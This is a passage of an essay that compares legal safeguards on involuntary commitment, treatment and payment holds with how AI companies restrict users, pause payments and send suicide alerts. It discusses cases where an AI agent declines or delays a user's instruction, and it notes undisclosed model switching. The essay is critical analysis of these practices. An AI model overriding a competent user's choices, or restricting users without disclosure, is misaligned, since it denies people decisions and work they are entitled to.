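Nebraska officials moved Larry Jones, a convicted robber, from prison to a mental hospital after he set his mattress on fire and burned himself badly. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that his sentence did not by itself allow the state to class him as mentally ill and treat him against his will. He was entitled to written notice, a hearing, written reasons and an independent decision-maker, who could still work for the prison or the hospital. Four justices thought he needed a lawyer. Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote decided the question, thought "qualified and independent" help was enough, which a mental health professional might be able to provide.

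The Court had been less demanding the year before, in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979). Georgia let parents place a child in a mental hospital if the hospital agreed, and let the state do the same with children in its care. The Court required a neutral person to check that the child needed to be there, but one of the hospital's own doctors could do this if they were free to refuse the admission. The doctor had to interview the child, and the hospital had to review the case periodically.

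Chief Justice Burger reasoned that parents usually act out of love, that a formal hearing could set them against their child, and that the need for hospital care is mainly a medical question. The argument about parents did not apply to J.R., whom the state had placed in seven foster homes before having him admitted at age seven. Three justices would have required a hearing before the state could commit a child in its custody.

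*Washington v. Harper* (1990) concerned Walter Harper, a prisoner who refused antipsychotic drugs. Under the prison's policy, a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official decided whether to medicate him anyway. None of them could be involved in his current treatment. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that he had no right to have a judge decide instead. It thought doctors were better placed than judges to assess the drugs, and gave weight to the prison's need to keep staff and other inmates safe. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that the panel members could not be impartial about a colleague's prescription.

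New York's highest court took a different view of psychiatric patients in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986). State regulations let a patient who refused drugs appeal to more senior hospital staff. The court called determining capacity "uniquely a judicial, not a medical function". It held that, except in an emergency, a judge must decide whether the patient has the capacity to make the decision before the hospital can medicate a patient who refuses, and that the patient must have a lawyer.

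The courts differed partly because New York's judges were applying their state constitution, which can require more than the federal one. The courts were also answering different questions. Doctors are largely the right people to judge whether a child needs hospital care or a drug suits a patient. But whether the patient may decide for himself is a question about his rights, and a doctor who wants to treat him is badly placed to answer it. Mrs Candura's doctors, for example, questioned her competence only when she refused the amputation. *Harper* also depended partly on the need to protect other people, which doesn't apply to a patient who threatens nobody.

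A similar division would make sense in an AI company. Its safety staff may be the best people to judge whether a message describes an emergency. For a short, narrow restriction, it is probably enough for a second employee who played no part in the first decision to hear the user's objection. But if the company wants to restrict someone for months because he supposedly cannot decide for himself, its own employees shouldn't have the last word.

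### Hearings in name only

Burger also trusted doctors in *Parham* because he thought the protection of a formal commitment hearing might be "more illusory than real". He cited research in which such hearings averaged between 3.8 and 9.2 minutes. The law professor Fred Cohen (1966) had watched a Texas court deal with forty commitment cases in 75 minutes. *Gault* did not reliably get children lawyers either. Two decades later, Barry Feld (1988) compared six states and found that in three of them, around half or more of the children had no lawyer.

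A hurried hearing can be worse than none, because anyone who reviews the case later may assume that somebody tested the evidence. Still, Burger's figures support improving hearings as much as abandoning them. The dismissals in New York suggest that a hearing can catch many mistakes when the child has a lawyer.

Human review of AI decisions could fail in the same way. An employee who has twenty seconds to confirm each flag will confirm nearly all of them. A company that relies on human review should publish how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overturn the system's decision. If they almost never overturn it, either the system is very accurate or the reviewers are not really checking it.

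### The patient who did not object

People who do not protest their confinement are easier to overlook. HL, an autistic man who could not speak, had lived in Bournewood Hospital in Surrey for more than thirty years before he moved in with paid carers in 1994. In July 1997 he became agitated at a day centre and began hitting himself. A doctor sedated him, and he was soon back in the hospital. Because he did not try to leave, the staff admitted him informally rather than under the Mental Health Act, which would have given him a right to an independent review. At first they kept his carers from visiting, in case he wanted to go home with them.

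The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the patient had not been detained. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *HL v United Kingdom* (2004), because the staff had controlled every part of his life and would have stopped him if he had tried to leave. The court did not doubt their good faith, but no rules governed who could admit a patient like him, for what purpose, for how long or with what checks.

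His own case shows how much those checks could matter. In October 1997 the Court of Appeal ruled that his informal detention was unlawful, and the hospital then detained him formally under the Act. This allowed him to ask for a review, and he was back with his carers within six weeks.

The UK government responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which took effect in England and Wales in 2009. A hospital or care home that needs to detain someone who lacks capacity to agree must apply to a public authority, now usually the local council. Assessors from outside the person's care team check whether he has capacity and whether the arrangement is in his best interests. An authorisation lasts at most a year. The person also gets a representative and can challenge the authorisation in court.

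How many people this covers depends on what counts as detention. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that people who could not consent were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, even if they were happy. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage." One of the three people in the case lived with a foster mother she loved and had never tried to leave.

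The councils could not keep up with applications, which rose in England from fewer than 14,000 in 2013–14 to about 332,000 in 2023–24. At the end of that year about 124,000 were unfinished, and councils had met the usual 21-day deadline in only about a fifth of cases. Parliament passed a simpler scheme in 2019, but the government repeatedly put off introducing it.

On 2 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change the official guidance so that people who lacked capacity could consent to their living arrangements by expressing their wishes and feelings. Seven justices unanimously allowed the change. They held that courts must consider the whole situation, including how normal the home is, why the restrictions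 exist and whether the person objects. Someone who knows enough about where he lives to show whether he is happy there may be able to give "valid consent", even if he lacks the legal capacity to decide. If there is serious doubt about his feelings, nobody should infer that he consents. *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note to judges who handle these cases, told them to stop following *Cheshire West* immediately.

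The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Beyond capacity*, expects far fewer people to count as deprived of their liberty after the ruling. Three charities that took part in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", Local Government Lawyer reported. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers point out that the ruling cannot be appealed to the European Court because it did not decide any particular person's rights.

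Under the old test, assessors visited people who plainly liked where they lived, while others waited months for a first visit. Reducing the number of assessments could help those who need them most. But it is risky, because the staff who run a home will often be the first to judge whether a resident is content, and so whether anyone from outside needs to check. HL's hospital took his failure to leave as a reason not to detain him formally. He would probably still count as detained today, because he was visibly distressed and the staff kept his carers away, but a calmer man in the same ward might not.

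Likewise, an AI company should not assume that users accept a restriction because they keep using the account, since many may not know about it. Even under the 2026 ruling, a person has to be aware of his situation before anyone can treat him as content with it, so a company cannot infer consent to a restriction it has not disclosed. It also should not rely on users to discover that a restriction is no longer needed. Each restriction should end on a fixed date unless someone reviews the case and finds a current reason to renew it.

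### How AI users can appeal

The table compares what users can find out and who will hear their objections. The last two rows describe European Union laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Restriction or law | What the user should learn | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a conversation | That the model has declined, and sometimes why | Usually nobody, though the user can rephrase or go elsewhere |
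| Temporary switch to another ChatGPT model | Which model is answering, if the user asks | Nobody |
| Suspended account | That the company has suspended it, often with a general reason | Company staff, if the user appeals |
| Digital Services Act | The facts and rule relied on, and whether software made the decision | On online platforms, the company under human supervision, then an outside dispute body |
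| GDPR | That a significant decision was fully automated, and the logic behind it | A person at the company, then a regulator or court |

When an AI openly refuses a request, the lack of a formal appeal is tolerable if the user can go elsewhere. Hidden changes are a bigger problem. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a model other than the one the user had chosen. After users complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that ChatGPT would name the model if they asked, but users who had not noticed the change had no reason to ask.

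Account suspensions get better procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals, and Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many bans it reverses on appeal. But these channels are mainly for people suspected of breaking the rules, and the decorator is not accused of anything. An appeal form for disputing a policy violation would give him nowhere to say that he was betting for five friends.

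The Digital Services Act has a similar gap. It requires a company to give reasons when it restricts a user because his content is illegal or breaks its terms, but this may not cover a restriction imposed because he seems unwell. Its right to complain applies only to online platforms, which share users' content with the public, so it probably does not cover a private conversation with an AI agent. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or lending.

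The GDPR is more useful to him. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention, give his side and contest the result. A month without payments might well be significant enough, but a single refused request probably would not be. A company can avoid this rule by having an employee make the decision, but European regulators have said that a token human check does not count.

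The company could easily do more than the law requires. It could send the decorator a message listing the transfers that led to the pause, what it has paused, when the pause ends and how to reach a person who can lift it. If he appeals and wins, it should also delete the gambling label from his account so that the label can't count against him later. The judge who committed Gerald Gault relied partly on a two-year-old report that the boy had stolen a baseball glove, which had never led to a hearing because there was too little evidence.

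## Emergency action without consent

Some emergencies leave no time for notice and a hearing. A paramedic who finds a man unconscious on a station platform cannot explain the treatment she proposes and wait for his objections. The law lets her treat him at once and answer for it afterwards, because a right to be consulted would not help him if he died before he could exercise it.

People who find the ordinary process slow may start calling everything an emergency. Lawmakers have therefore usually limited this exception to cases where serious harm is imminent and there is too little time for the ordinary process. They allow only what is needed until that process can take place, and they set a deadline for it.

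### Short psychiatric holds

Under England's Mental Health Act 1983, two doctors must normally recommend a compulsory admission for assessment. One is enough when the need is urgent and waiting for the second would cause undesirable delay. The hospital may then hold the patient for 72 hours, or longer if a second doctor supports the admission within that time. California also allows a 72-hour hold, if there is probable cause to believe that a mental disorder has made someone dangerous or gravely disabled. A hospital that wants to hold the person for up to 14 more days must generally arrange a review hearing within four days. New York's emergency law permits a hold of up to 15 days, but a second doctor must confirm the need within 48 hours.

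These deadlines rightly put the burden of acting on whoever wants to keep holding the patient. If everyone forgets about her, the power to hold her expires, whereas Bournewood could have kept HL indefinitely unless someone challenged the hospital.

Even a short hold can do harm. The Allegheny County study examined holds of up to five days and found higher death rates in borderline cases. In 2022 New York City announced that police and other officials would use the state's emergency law to take more homeless people to hospital. Rogers reports that advocacy groups feared this would deter people with serious mental illness from seeking treatment.

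### Necessity in *Re F*

The House of Lords worked out the general principle behind the paramedic's authority in *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), usually called *Re F*. F was 36, had lived in a mental hospital since she was 14, and had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She had begun a sexual relationship with another patient, apparently willingly. The psychiatric evidence was that pregnancy would be disastrous for her, and her mother asked the court to allow a sterilisation. But no judge could consent for F, because the English courts had lost their parens patriae power over adults in 1960. The Law Lords had to find another legal basis for treating adults who cannot consent.

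Lord Goff based the justification for acting without consent on necessity. Someone who drags a stranger out of the path of a car commits no wrong. Roman law let people manage an absent owner's affairs, and the common law had long let a ship's master in a distant port act for an owner he could not reach. From the shipping and trading cases, Goff drew two requirements. It must be necessary to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person, and the action must be what a reasonable person would do in that person's best interests.

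Even in an emergency, nobody may step in when someone more appropriate is available and willing to act. The person's known wishes must also be respected, to the extent that the person can form them rationally. A surgeon who operates on an accident victim should do only what is reasonably required before the patient wakes up and can be asked.

Goff remarked that modern communications had solved the problem of a ship's master who could not reach the cargo's owner. An AI agent can ask its user immediately mid-conversation, and if she says no, her wishes are clear. Necessity therefore gives the agent very little authority over someone who is awake and replying, unless her replies show that she cannot think rationally about the danger.

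The House of Lords nevertheless declared F's sterilisation lawful, though she was in no immediate danger. Goff wrote that the principle "is one of necessity, not of emergency". If a patient will never be able to consent, there is no point in waiting, and her doctors may do whatever is in her best interests. That makes sense for dressing her or filling a tooth, but it is a weak justification for an irreversible operation. The judges thought doctors should ask a court first as a matter of good practice, but only Lord Griffiths would have made it compulsory. In HL's case nine years later, *In Re L (By His Next Friend GE)*, Lord Steyn complained that necessity "contains none of the safeguards of the 1983 Act". The Mental Capacity Act now governs most of these cases. A company that adopts the necessity principle should limit it to cases like the surgeon's, where the user will soon be able to speak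 for herself.

### Holding a suspicious payment

Financial firms have a similar problem with fraud, because money is very hard to recover once it leaves an account. Two sets of rules let them stop a payment before they investigate.

FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, has allowed them to hold suspicious payments since 2018. Under FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, a firm must reasonably believe that someone has exploited the customer or will try to, for example by gaining control of her money through deception or undue influence. In Britain, banks and other payment firms gained the power to delay payments for longer in October 2024. Lewis Silkin's *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024) links the change to the growth of purchase and romance scams. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based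 approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates these firms, explains how to use the power.

| | FINRA Rule 2165 | UK payment delays |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who seem unable to protect their own interests because of an impairment | Anyone sending sterling within the UK, except where the recipient starts the payment, as with most card purchases |
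| Trigger | Reasonable belief that financial exploitation has happened, is happening or will be attempted | Reasonable grounds, established by the end of the next business day, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer |
| Longest delay | 15 business days, plus 10 if an internal review supports the belief, plus 30 if the firm has also told a state authority or a court | The end of the fourth business day after the firm receives the order |
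| Notice | Within two business days, to everyone authorised on the account and any trusted contact, leaving out anyone unavailable or under suspicion | To the payer, with reasons, by the end of the next business day, unless the payer may be complicit or the law forbids it |
| Compensation | None in the rule | Interest and charges caused by the delay, but not lost opportunities |

Neither rule requires a firm to delay anything, but both require it to explain any delay quickly. An American firm must also record why it acted and who authorised the hold, and that person must have a supervisory, compliance or legal role. The FCA tells British firms that an unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions, since many honest customers have erratic accounts. A firm must release the money as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead, even if the rules would allow it to wait days longer.

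The American rule seems to return to classifying people by status, because it covers a mentally sharp 70-year-old solely because of her age. It is tolerable because both rules require a suspected wrongdoer. The firm doubts that the money will go where the customer believes it is going, and it need not dispute what she wants to do with it. FINRA considered letting firms act on declining capacity without any sign of exploitation, but said it had received too little comment to decide.

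The American time limits on holds may soon get longer. In August 2026 FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to raise the maximum hold from 55 business days to 145, almost seven months. It also proposed a "speed bump" of up to ten business days for customers of any age. In January, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* had proposed a speed bump of five days, which FINRA then preferred to ten partly out of concern for customers' autonomy. The case for longer holds is that investigators are slow. In a 2020 survey, about 53% of firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days.

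InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* quotes the head of a trade group who objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, wants holds to be mandatory. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, opposed requiring firms to notify a trusted contact about suspected fraud when the customer shows no sign of vulnerability. SIFMA seems right, because a healthy 40-year-old may not want his brother to learn what he was buying. The seven-month hold is also hard to defend as an emergency measure, because it would let the firm withhold a customer's money when a public agency has not answered the firm's letters.

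### Whether holds reduce fraud

The best evidence concerns American state laws, based on a 2016 Model Act, that let financial professionals report suspected exploitation and hold payments. States adopted these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without them. Exploitation of older people fell by about 15% of its average level in the states that adopted the laws, two of the researchers say in Rice Business Wisdom's *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*. An earlier draft of the study, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), put the fall in suspected cases at only 4% to 6%. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) found a stronger effect on high-value crimes and in places where older people were isolated.

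Part of this evidence comes from reports that financial firms send to the Treasury, so some of the fall could reflect a change in what they report. The researchers also found a fall in crimes recorded by the FBI, which makes that explanation less likely. They found no increase in customer complaints, but that measure would miss a customer who resented a hold and moved her account without complaining. The comparison also cannot measure the effect of Rule 2165 itself, because FINRA introduced it in every state at once.

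The FCA said it would collect data on payments delayed under the British rule. The most useful figure would be how many delayed payments prove legitimate, since that would show how much the power burdens honest customers.

If these laws work, they do so by permitting institutions to act. Rininger (2023) points out that permission creates no duty to stop a scam but may push a cautious institution into acting. When Florida extended the idea to banks, it gave them immunity from liability for delays made in good faith and with reasonable care, but required them to have training and policies in place before delaying anything (Florida Senate, 2024). A legislature that wanted to let AI companies pause payments could offer them the same immunity on the same condition.

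### Life savings for an online fiancé

Suppose a 61-year-old widow in Leeds tells her AI agent to send £140,000, nearly everything she has, to a man she met online in March. They are engaged but have never met in person. He says customs officers have impounded his equipment, and he wants the money paid into a British account in someone else's name. The agent tells her this closely resembles a common fraud. She replies that he warned her people would say that, and repeats the instruction.

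Nothing suggests that she lacks capacity. She knows what £140,000 is and what her life would be like without it. But she may be wrong about whether her fiancé exists, which matters more than anything else in the decision. She resembles Mill's traveller on the unsafe bridge, except that she has already heard the warning and does not believe it.

The agent needs no special authority to decline to make the payment. It also has a reason to decline apart from her own good, because it would probably be helping a criminal. But she can make the payment herself in her bank's app, perhaps with the man coaching her by text, and the bank would then see the transfer but not the conversation that led to it.

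Pausing the payment for a day needs little more authority, as long as she can still pay by other means and knows when the pause ends. If the man is who he says he is, a day's delay would do her very little harm, so even a modest chance of fraud justifies it. But if she had moved the money into an account that only the agent could operate, the pause would block the payment completely, and the company would need a term she had accepted or a power given by law. The UK regulations empower only payment firms, and access to a customer's bank account does not make an AI company one.

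The agent should use the day to look for something that might change her mind or its own. A video call proves little now that software can fake one. She could ask why the account is in another name, or search for his photographs online. She could dial 159, which connects British customers to their bank's fraud team. The agent could offer to stay on the line and help her explain the situation.

Notifying the bank without her agreement is a bigger step, because it discloses a private relationship that she may be embarrassed about. The company would need her consent, perhaps given when she set up payments, or a ground in data protection law for sharing information to prevent fraud. The bank is otherwise a good choice because it already holds her account, can legally delay the payment, and must give her reasons and decide within days. It is also the "more appropriate person" Lord Goff had in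 mind. The agent should report only the payment and the grounds for suspicion, leave out what she has written about her late husband, and tell her what it has done. If she never agreed to such a report, the company should probably only decline the payment and urge her to call, unless the evidence is close to conclusive, such as an account number that other victims have reported.

The agent already has her instruction, which is all it needs to send the money, but the instruction doesn't oblige it to do so. British banks must reimburse many victims of this kind of fraud, but generally only up to £85,000, so she would still lose at least £55,000. Her bank might also argue that she was grossly negligent to ignore the warnings.

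She may still insist on the transfer when the day is over. Some firms told FCA officials that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by going to another bank, so persuading her matters at least as much as blocking the payment. If she says she knows he may not be real and would rather lose the money than never find out, she is no longer deceived about the risk. The agent can still decline to make the transfer, but it has no good ground for doing more.

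### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Unlike a payment delay, an alert about suicide can't be undone. But the case for sending an alert is also much stronger than the case for delaying a payment, because the death it is meant to prevent would be irreversible too.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had told her parents about her anxiety and poor sleep, and around Thanksgiving she first used the word "depression", but her parents, best friend and therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry.

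The chatbot, Harry, had recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, had asked in a 2025 New York Times essay whether the chatbot should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened.

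Reiley's question is understandable, because the system had information that everyone who loved her daughter lacked, and several of them were in a good position to act on it. Reiley also believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If it did, the company owed her daughter more than a bystander would.

But for most of those months there was time to ask her. Under Lord Goff's test, a stranger who can speak to the person should do so before acting without her knowledge. Rottenberg had a therapist, whom she was not telling, and the chatbot could have kept bringing that up. It could have offered to help her write three sentences to the therapist, asked what she was afraid would happen if she sent them, and asked again the next day. It could also have refused to keep playing a therapist who kept the secret. None of this required acting without her consent. Nobody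 can know whether it would have saved her, but it might well have helped more than giving her a phone number.

### The harm an alert can do

In the United States, an alert often brings the police. The Washington Post identified 178 cases between 2019 and 2021 in which officers shot and killed the person they had been called to help. That is a tiny share of all such visits, and many more people survive because somebody came. But a company that sent alerts automatically could greatly increase the number of visits. NPR calculates from OpenAI's figures that over 1.35 million users express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT each week. Based on the same figures, the better of the two hypothetical detectors described earlier would produce about two million flags a week, some 900,000 of them mistaken.

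Counsellors on crisis lines can also send emergency services without a caller's agreement, but they seldom need to. The 988 line reports that fewer than 2% of its calls involve emergency services, and in some of those the caller agrees. Counsellors mostly talk with callers and agree a plan with them for the next few hours.

People also change what they say when they fear the consequences. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. About 70% cited fear of practical consequences, above all being put in hospital. Many expected this even if they admitted to quite mild thoughts. The sample is small and none of the clients were talking to a chatbot. But a company that sent unannounced alerts would give its users good reason for the same fear, and someone like Rottenberg might then have told nobody.

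### What companies and statutes now require

Companies mostly distinguish between adults and minors. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its human reviewers might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. A year later, its spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT refuses to provide harmful information, encourages users to contact a trusted person or a professional, and connects them with local crisis services. With all three measures, the user decides whether to contact anyone. Adults can also name a Trusted Contact in advance. Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults, and in December 2025 it described a classifier that shows users a banner with sources of help when a conversation suggests risk.

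OpenAI introduced parental alerts for teenagers' accounts in September 2025. If its systems detect possible self-harm in an account linked to a parent's, a small trained team reviews the case and contacts the parent by email, text or phone notification if it sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI said it was also working out when to contact emergency services if a life was in danger and it could not reach a parent. Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms linked to suicide or self-harm, and that it was preparing similar alerts for conversations with its AI.

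Alerting parents is easier to justify than alerting an adult's relatives. Parents already have legal responsibility for the child, and a teenager who has accepted a link to a parent's account has some warning that the company may contact that parent. But alerting a parent can still do harm, for example when a boy is suicidal because his father hits him, or because he is gay and his parents are hostile to gay people. The reviewers therefore need to be able to alert someone else instead, and a message to a parent should describe the danger without passing on the conversation.

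Legislators require less than the companies already do. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars a company from operating a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Neither law requires a company to tell a parent, a relative or the police.

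*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) gives a company no general duty to report users who endanger only themselves, though people who think such a duty already exists often have this case in mind. Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect the victim. That duty belongs with the police power because it protects someone who never accepted the risk. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeal court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not warned the parents of a suicidal patient, although therapists must still take proper care of such patients.

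### When an alert without consent is justified

Without a prior agreement, an AI company should alert someone about an adult only in a situation like the surgeon's, where the user has been hurt or is about to be, and either cannot answer or cannot reason about the danger. A person at the company should check the conversation first if that takes minutes, but not if it would delay the call by an hour. The company should ask for an ambulance or, where one is available, a mental health crisis team. It should share only the location and what the responders need to know, and tell the user that help is coming unless this would plainly increase the danger.

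The company should then treat the alert as something it has to justify. Within a day or two, someone who played no part in the decision should read the conversation, find out what happened when help arrived, and tell the user who was contacted and why. If the alert was a mistake, the company should apologise. It should also count these mistakes and publish the total, because users deciding whether to confide in a chatbot have a right to know how often it has mistakenly sent strangers to someone's home.

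## Consent given in advance

Suppose that last month, after a friend died on a similar route, the man planning the winter crossing told his agent to stop him if he ever tried to go alone in winter. Tonight he tells it to book the trip anyway. If the agent holds off, it is following his earlier instruction rather than its own opinion of the risk, but it is also disobeying his current one.

### Planning for a loss of capacity

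A power of attorney authorises someone to act for another person, for example by selling her house. Traditionally this authority ended if she lost capacity, which is when many people need it most, so legislators created versions that continue. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can make a lasting power of attorney if an independent person certifies that she understands it and that nobody is pressuring her. An attorney who manages her money can act while she has capacity, with her permission. An attorney who makes health decisions for her can act only when she lacks the capacity to make the decision herself. She can revoke either power while she has the capacity to do so.

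In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well writes down which treatments they would want or refuse in a future crisis. They can also name a person to decide for them, as *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* notes. In English law, an advance directive that is clearly established and fits the circumstances has the same status as a competent adult's decision made at the time, according to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*. But doctors can usually medicate a detained psychiatric patient despite an earlier refusal. Vermont had a similar exception until *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), in which a federal appeals court held that it discriminated against people with mental illness.

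Joint crisis plans serve the same purpose as advance directives, but the patient writes the plan with the treatment team, and a member of the team also signs it. *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness* explains that the two also differ in legal force.

A self-binding directive goes further. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, patients can use one to agree in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and they cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis they wrote it for. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives, while German law does not.

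### Why an earlier decision should count

People who have had several episodes of mania often know what harm the next one will do. Gergel and Owen (2015) argue in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that letting trusted people enforce treatment can seem the most rational choice, even though it is traumatic. In the British survey behind *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, 82% of the 565 patients who answered the question favoured such directives, mostly because illness distorts their thinking.

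The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued more generally in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. A patient with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so he thought others should follow what she decided when she could, even if she now seems content. Rebecca Dresser (1995) objected that the contented patient has interests of her own, and that her younger self may have misjudged what dementia would be like.

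Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a young Russian aristocrat who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives away the land and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, whatever he says later. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might feel bound to the young man, as though the older one were someone else. But if the older man really is someone else, he can object that a stranger should not be able to give away his land.

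These arguments matter most when the person who consented still has capacity later. If he has lost it, somebody has to decide for him, and his own instructions are usually a better guide than a relative's prediction. If he still has it, he has made two competent decisions, and the law normally follows the later one. A patient who has signed a consent form can still refuse the operation, as Mrs Candura did. Mill thought that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free", so nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery.

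This is awkward for self-binding directives because they work best early in an episode. A manic woman may spend her savings in the first few days, while she could still pass a test of capacity. If her doctors wait until she clearly fails it, the money may be gone. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that supporters usually want doctors to enforce these directives when the patient is probably still legally competent.

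People sometimes bind their competent later selves, for instance by putting money into a savings account that bars withdrawals for a year. The bank enforces the agreement by refusing to pay out early, without physically restraining the saver. Advance consent therefore seems strong enough to justify a refusal or a short delay against a competent person's present wishes, but not to justify confining him.

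In the mountain case, the agent should remind the man what he asked for and why. If he had agreed to a one-day wait, the agent can hold the booking for a day. If he then still wants to go and is thinking clearly, the agent should accept his new decision. If his messages are confused, the agent should give last month's request much more weight.

### Whether advance plans reduce compulsory admission

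The first trials had conflicting results. Alexia Papageorgiou and colleagues (2002) had London inpatients fill in a booklet of preferences before they left hospital. Within a year, 19% of them were readmitted under compulsion, compared with 21% of patients who got no booklet. Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004) tested joint crisis plans with 160 people, and 13% of those offered a plan were admitted or treated compulsorily, compared with 27% of the rest. But when Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested the plans with 569 people, the figures were 18% and 20%. Some clinicians in that trial had combined the planning meeting with a routine review and paid little attention to what the patient wanted.

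*Psychiatric Advance Directives, a Possible Way to Overcome Coercion and Promote Empowerment* (Khazaal, Manghi and colleagues, 2014) described the evidence as mixed. A 2019 meta-analysis of the five most robust trials was more encouraging, estimating that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022), a later French trial, supports that estimate. It followed 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had had a compulsory admission in the previous year and had capacity when they joined. Half could write a directive with a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. Over the next year, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of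 the control group.

The directives seem mainly to have changed how people entered hospital. In the directive group, 35.7% were admitted at least once, slightly fewer than the 39.9% in the control group. But every control patient who was admitted was compelled at least once, while 17 of the 70 patients admitted in the directive group went in only voluntarily. Only 29 people in the directive group used their directive in a crisis, so the conversations with peer workers may have helped as much as the document. The psychiatrists also knew which group each patient was in, which could have influenced their decisions about compulsion.

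The trial's clearest lesson is that people rarely write advance directives unless someone sits down with them. Researchers explained the directives thoroughly to the control group and left them free to write one, and 7.1% did. In the group offered a peer worker's help, 54.6% did. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) had found an even wider gap in the United States, where 61% of patients completed a directive after a guided session and 3% did without one.

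### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out on 7 May 2026, applies advance consent to alerts about suicide. Suppose a teacher who has twice been severely depressed wants her brother to know if it happens again. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), she can nominate one adult in her settings. Her brother gets an invitation that describes the role, and he has a week to accept. If he doesn't, she can choose someone else. He needs no ChatGPT account, can leave the role later and is not responsible for keeping her safe, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*.

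Some months later, she writes something that OpenAI's automated monitoring flags as a possible sign of serious danger. ChatGPT tells her it may notify her brother and suggests ways she could start a conversation with him herself. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, her brother gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It tells him that she may have discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks him to check on her, but includes nothing she wrote. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also promises that if she gets no warning, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify him.

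| Step | Legal safeguard it resembles | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating a contact | Choosing an attorney | Nobody checks that the user understands the choice or is free from pressure |
| Acceptance within a week | An attorney's agreement to act | The contact takes on no legal duty |
| Automated detection | Evidence in a commitment case | OpenAI states no standard of proof and publishes no error rate |
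| Warning to the user | Notice | There is no formal way to object |
| Human review within about an hour | A neutral decision-maker | The reviewers work within OpenAI's own process, and no outside body checks their decisions |
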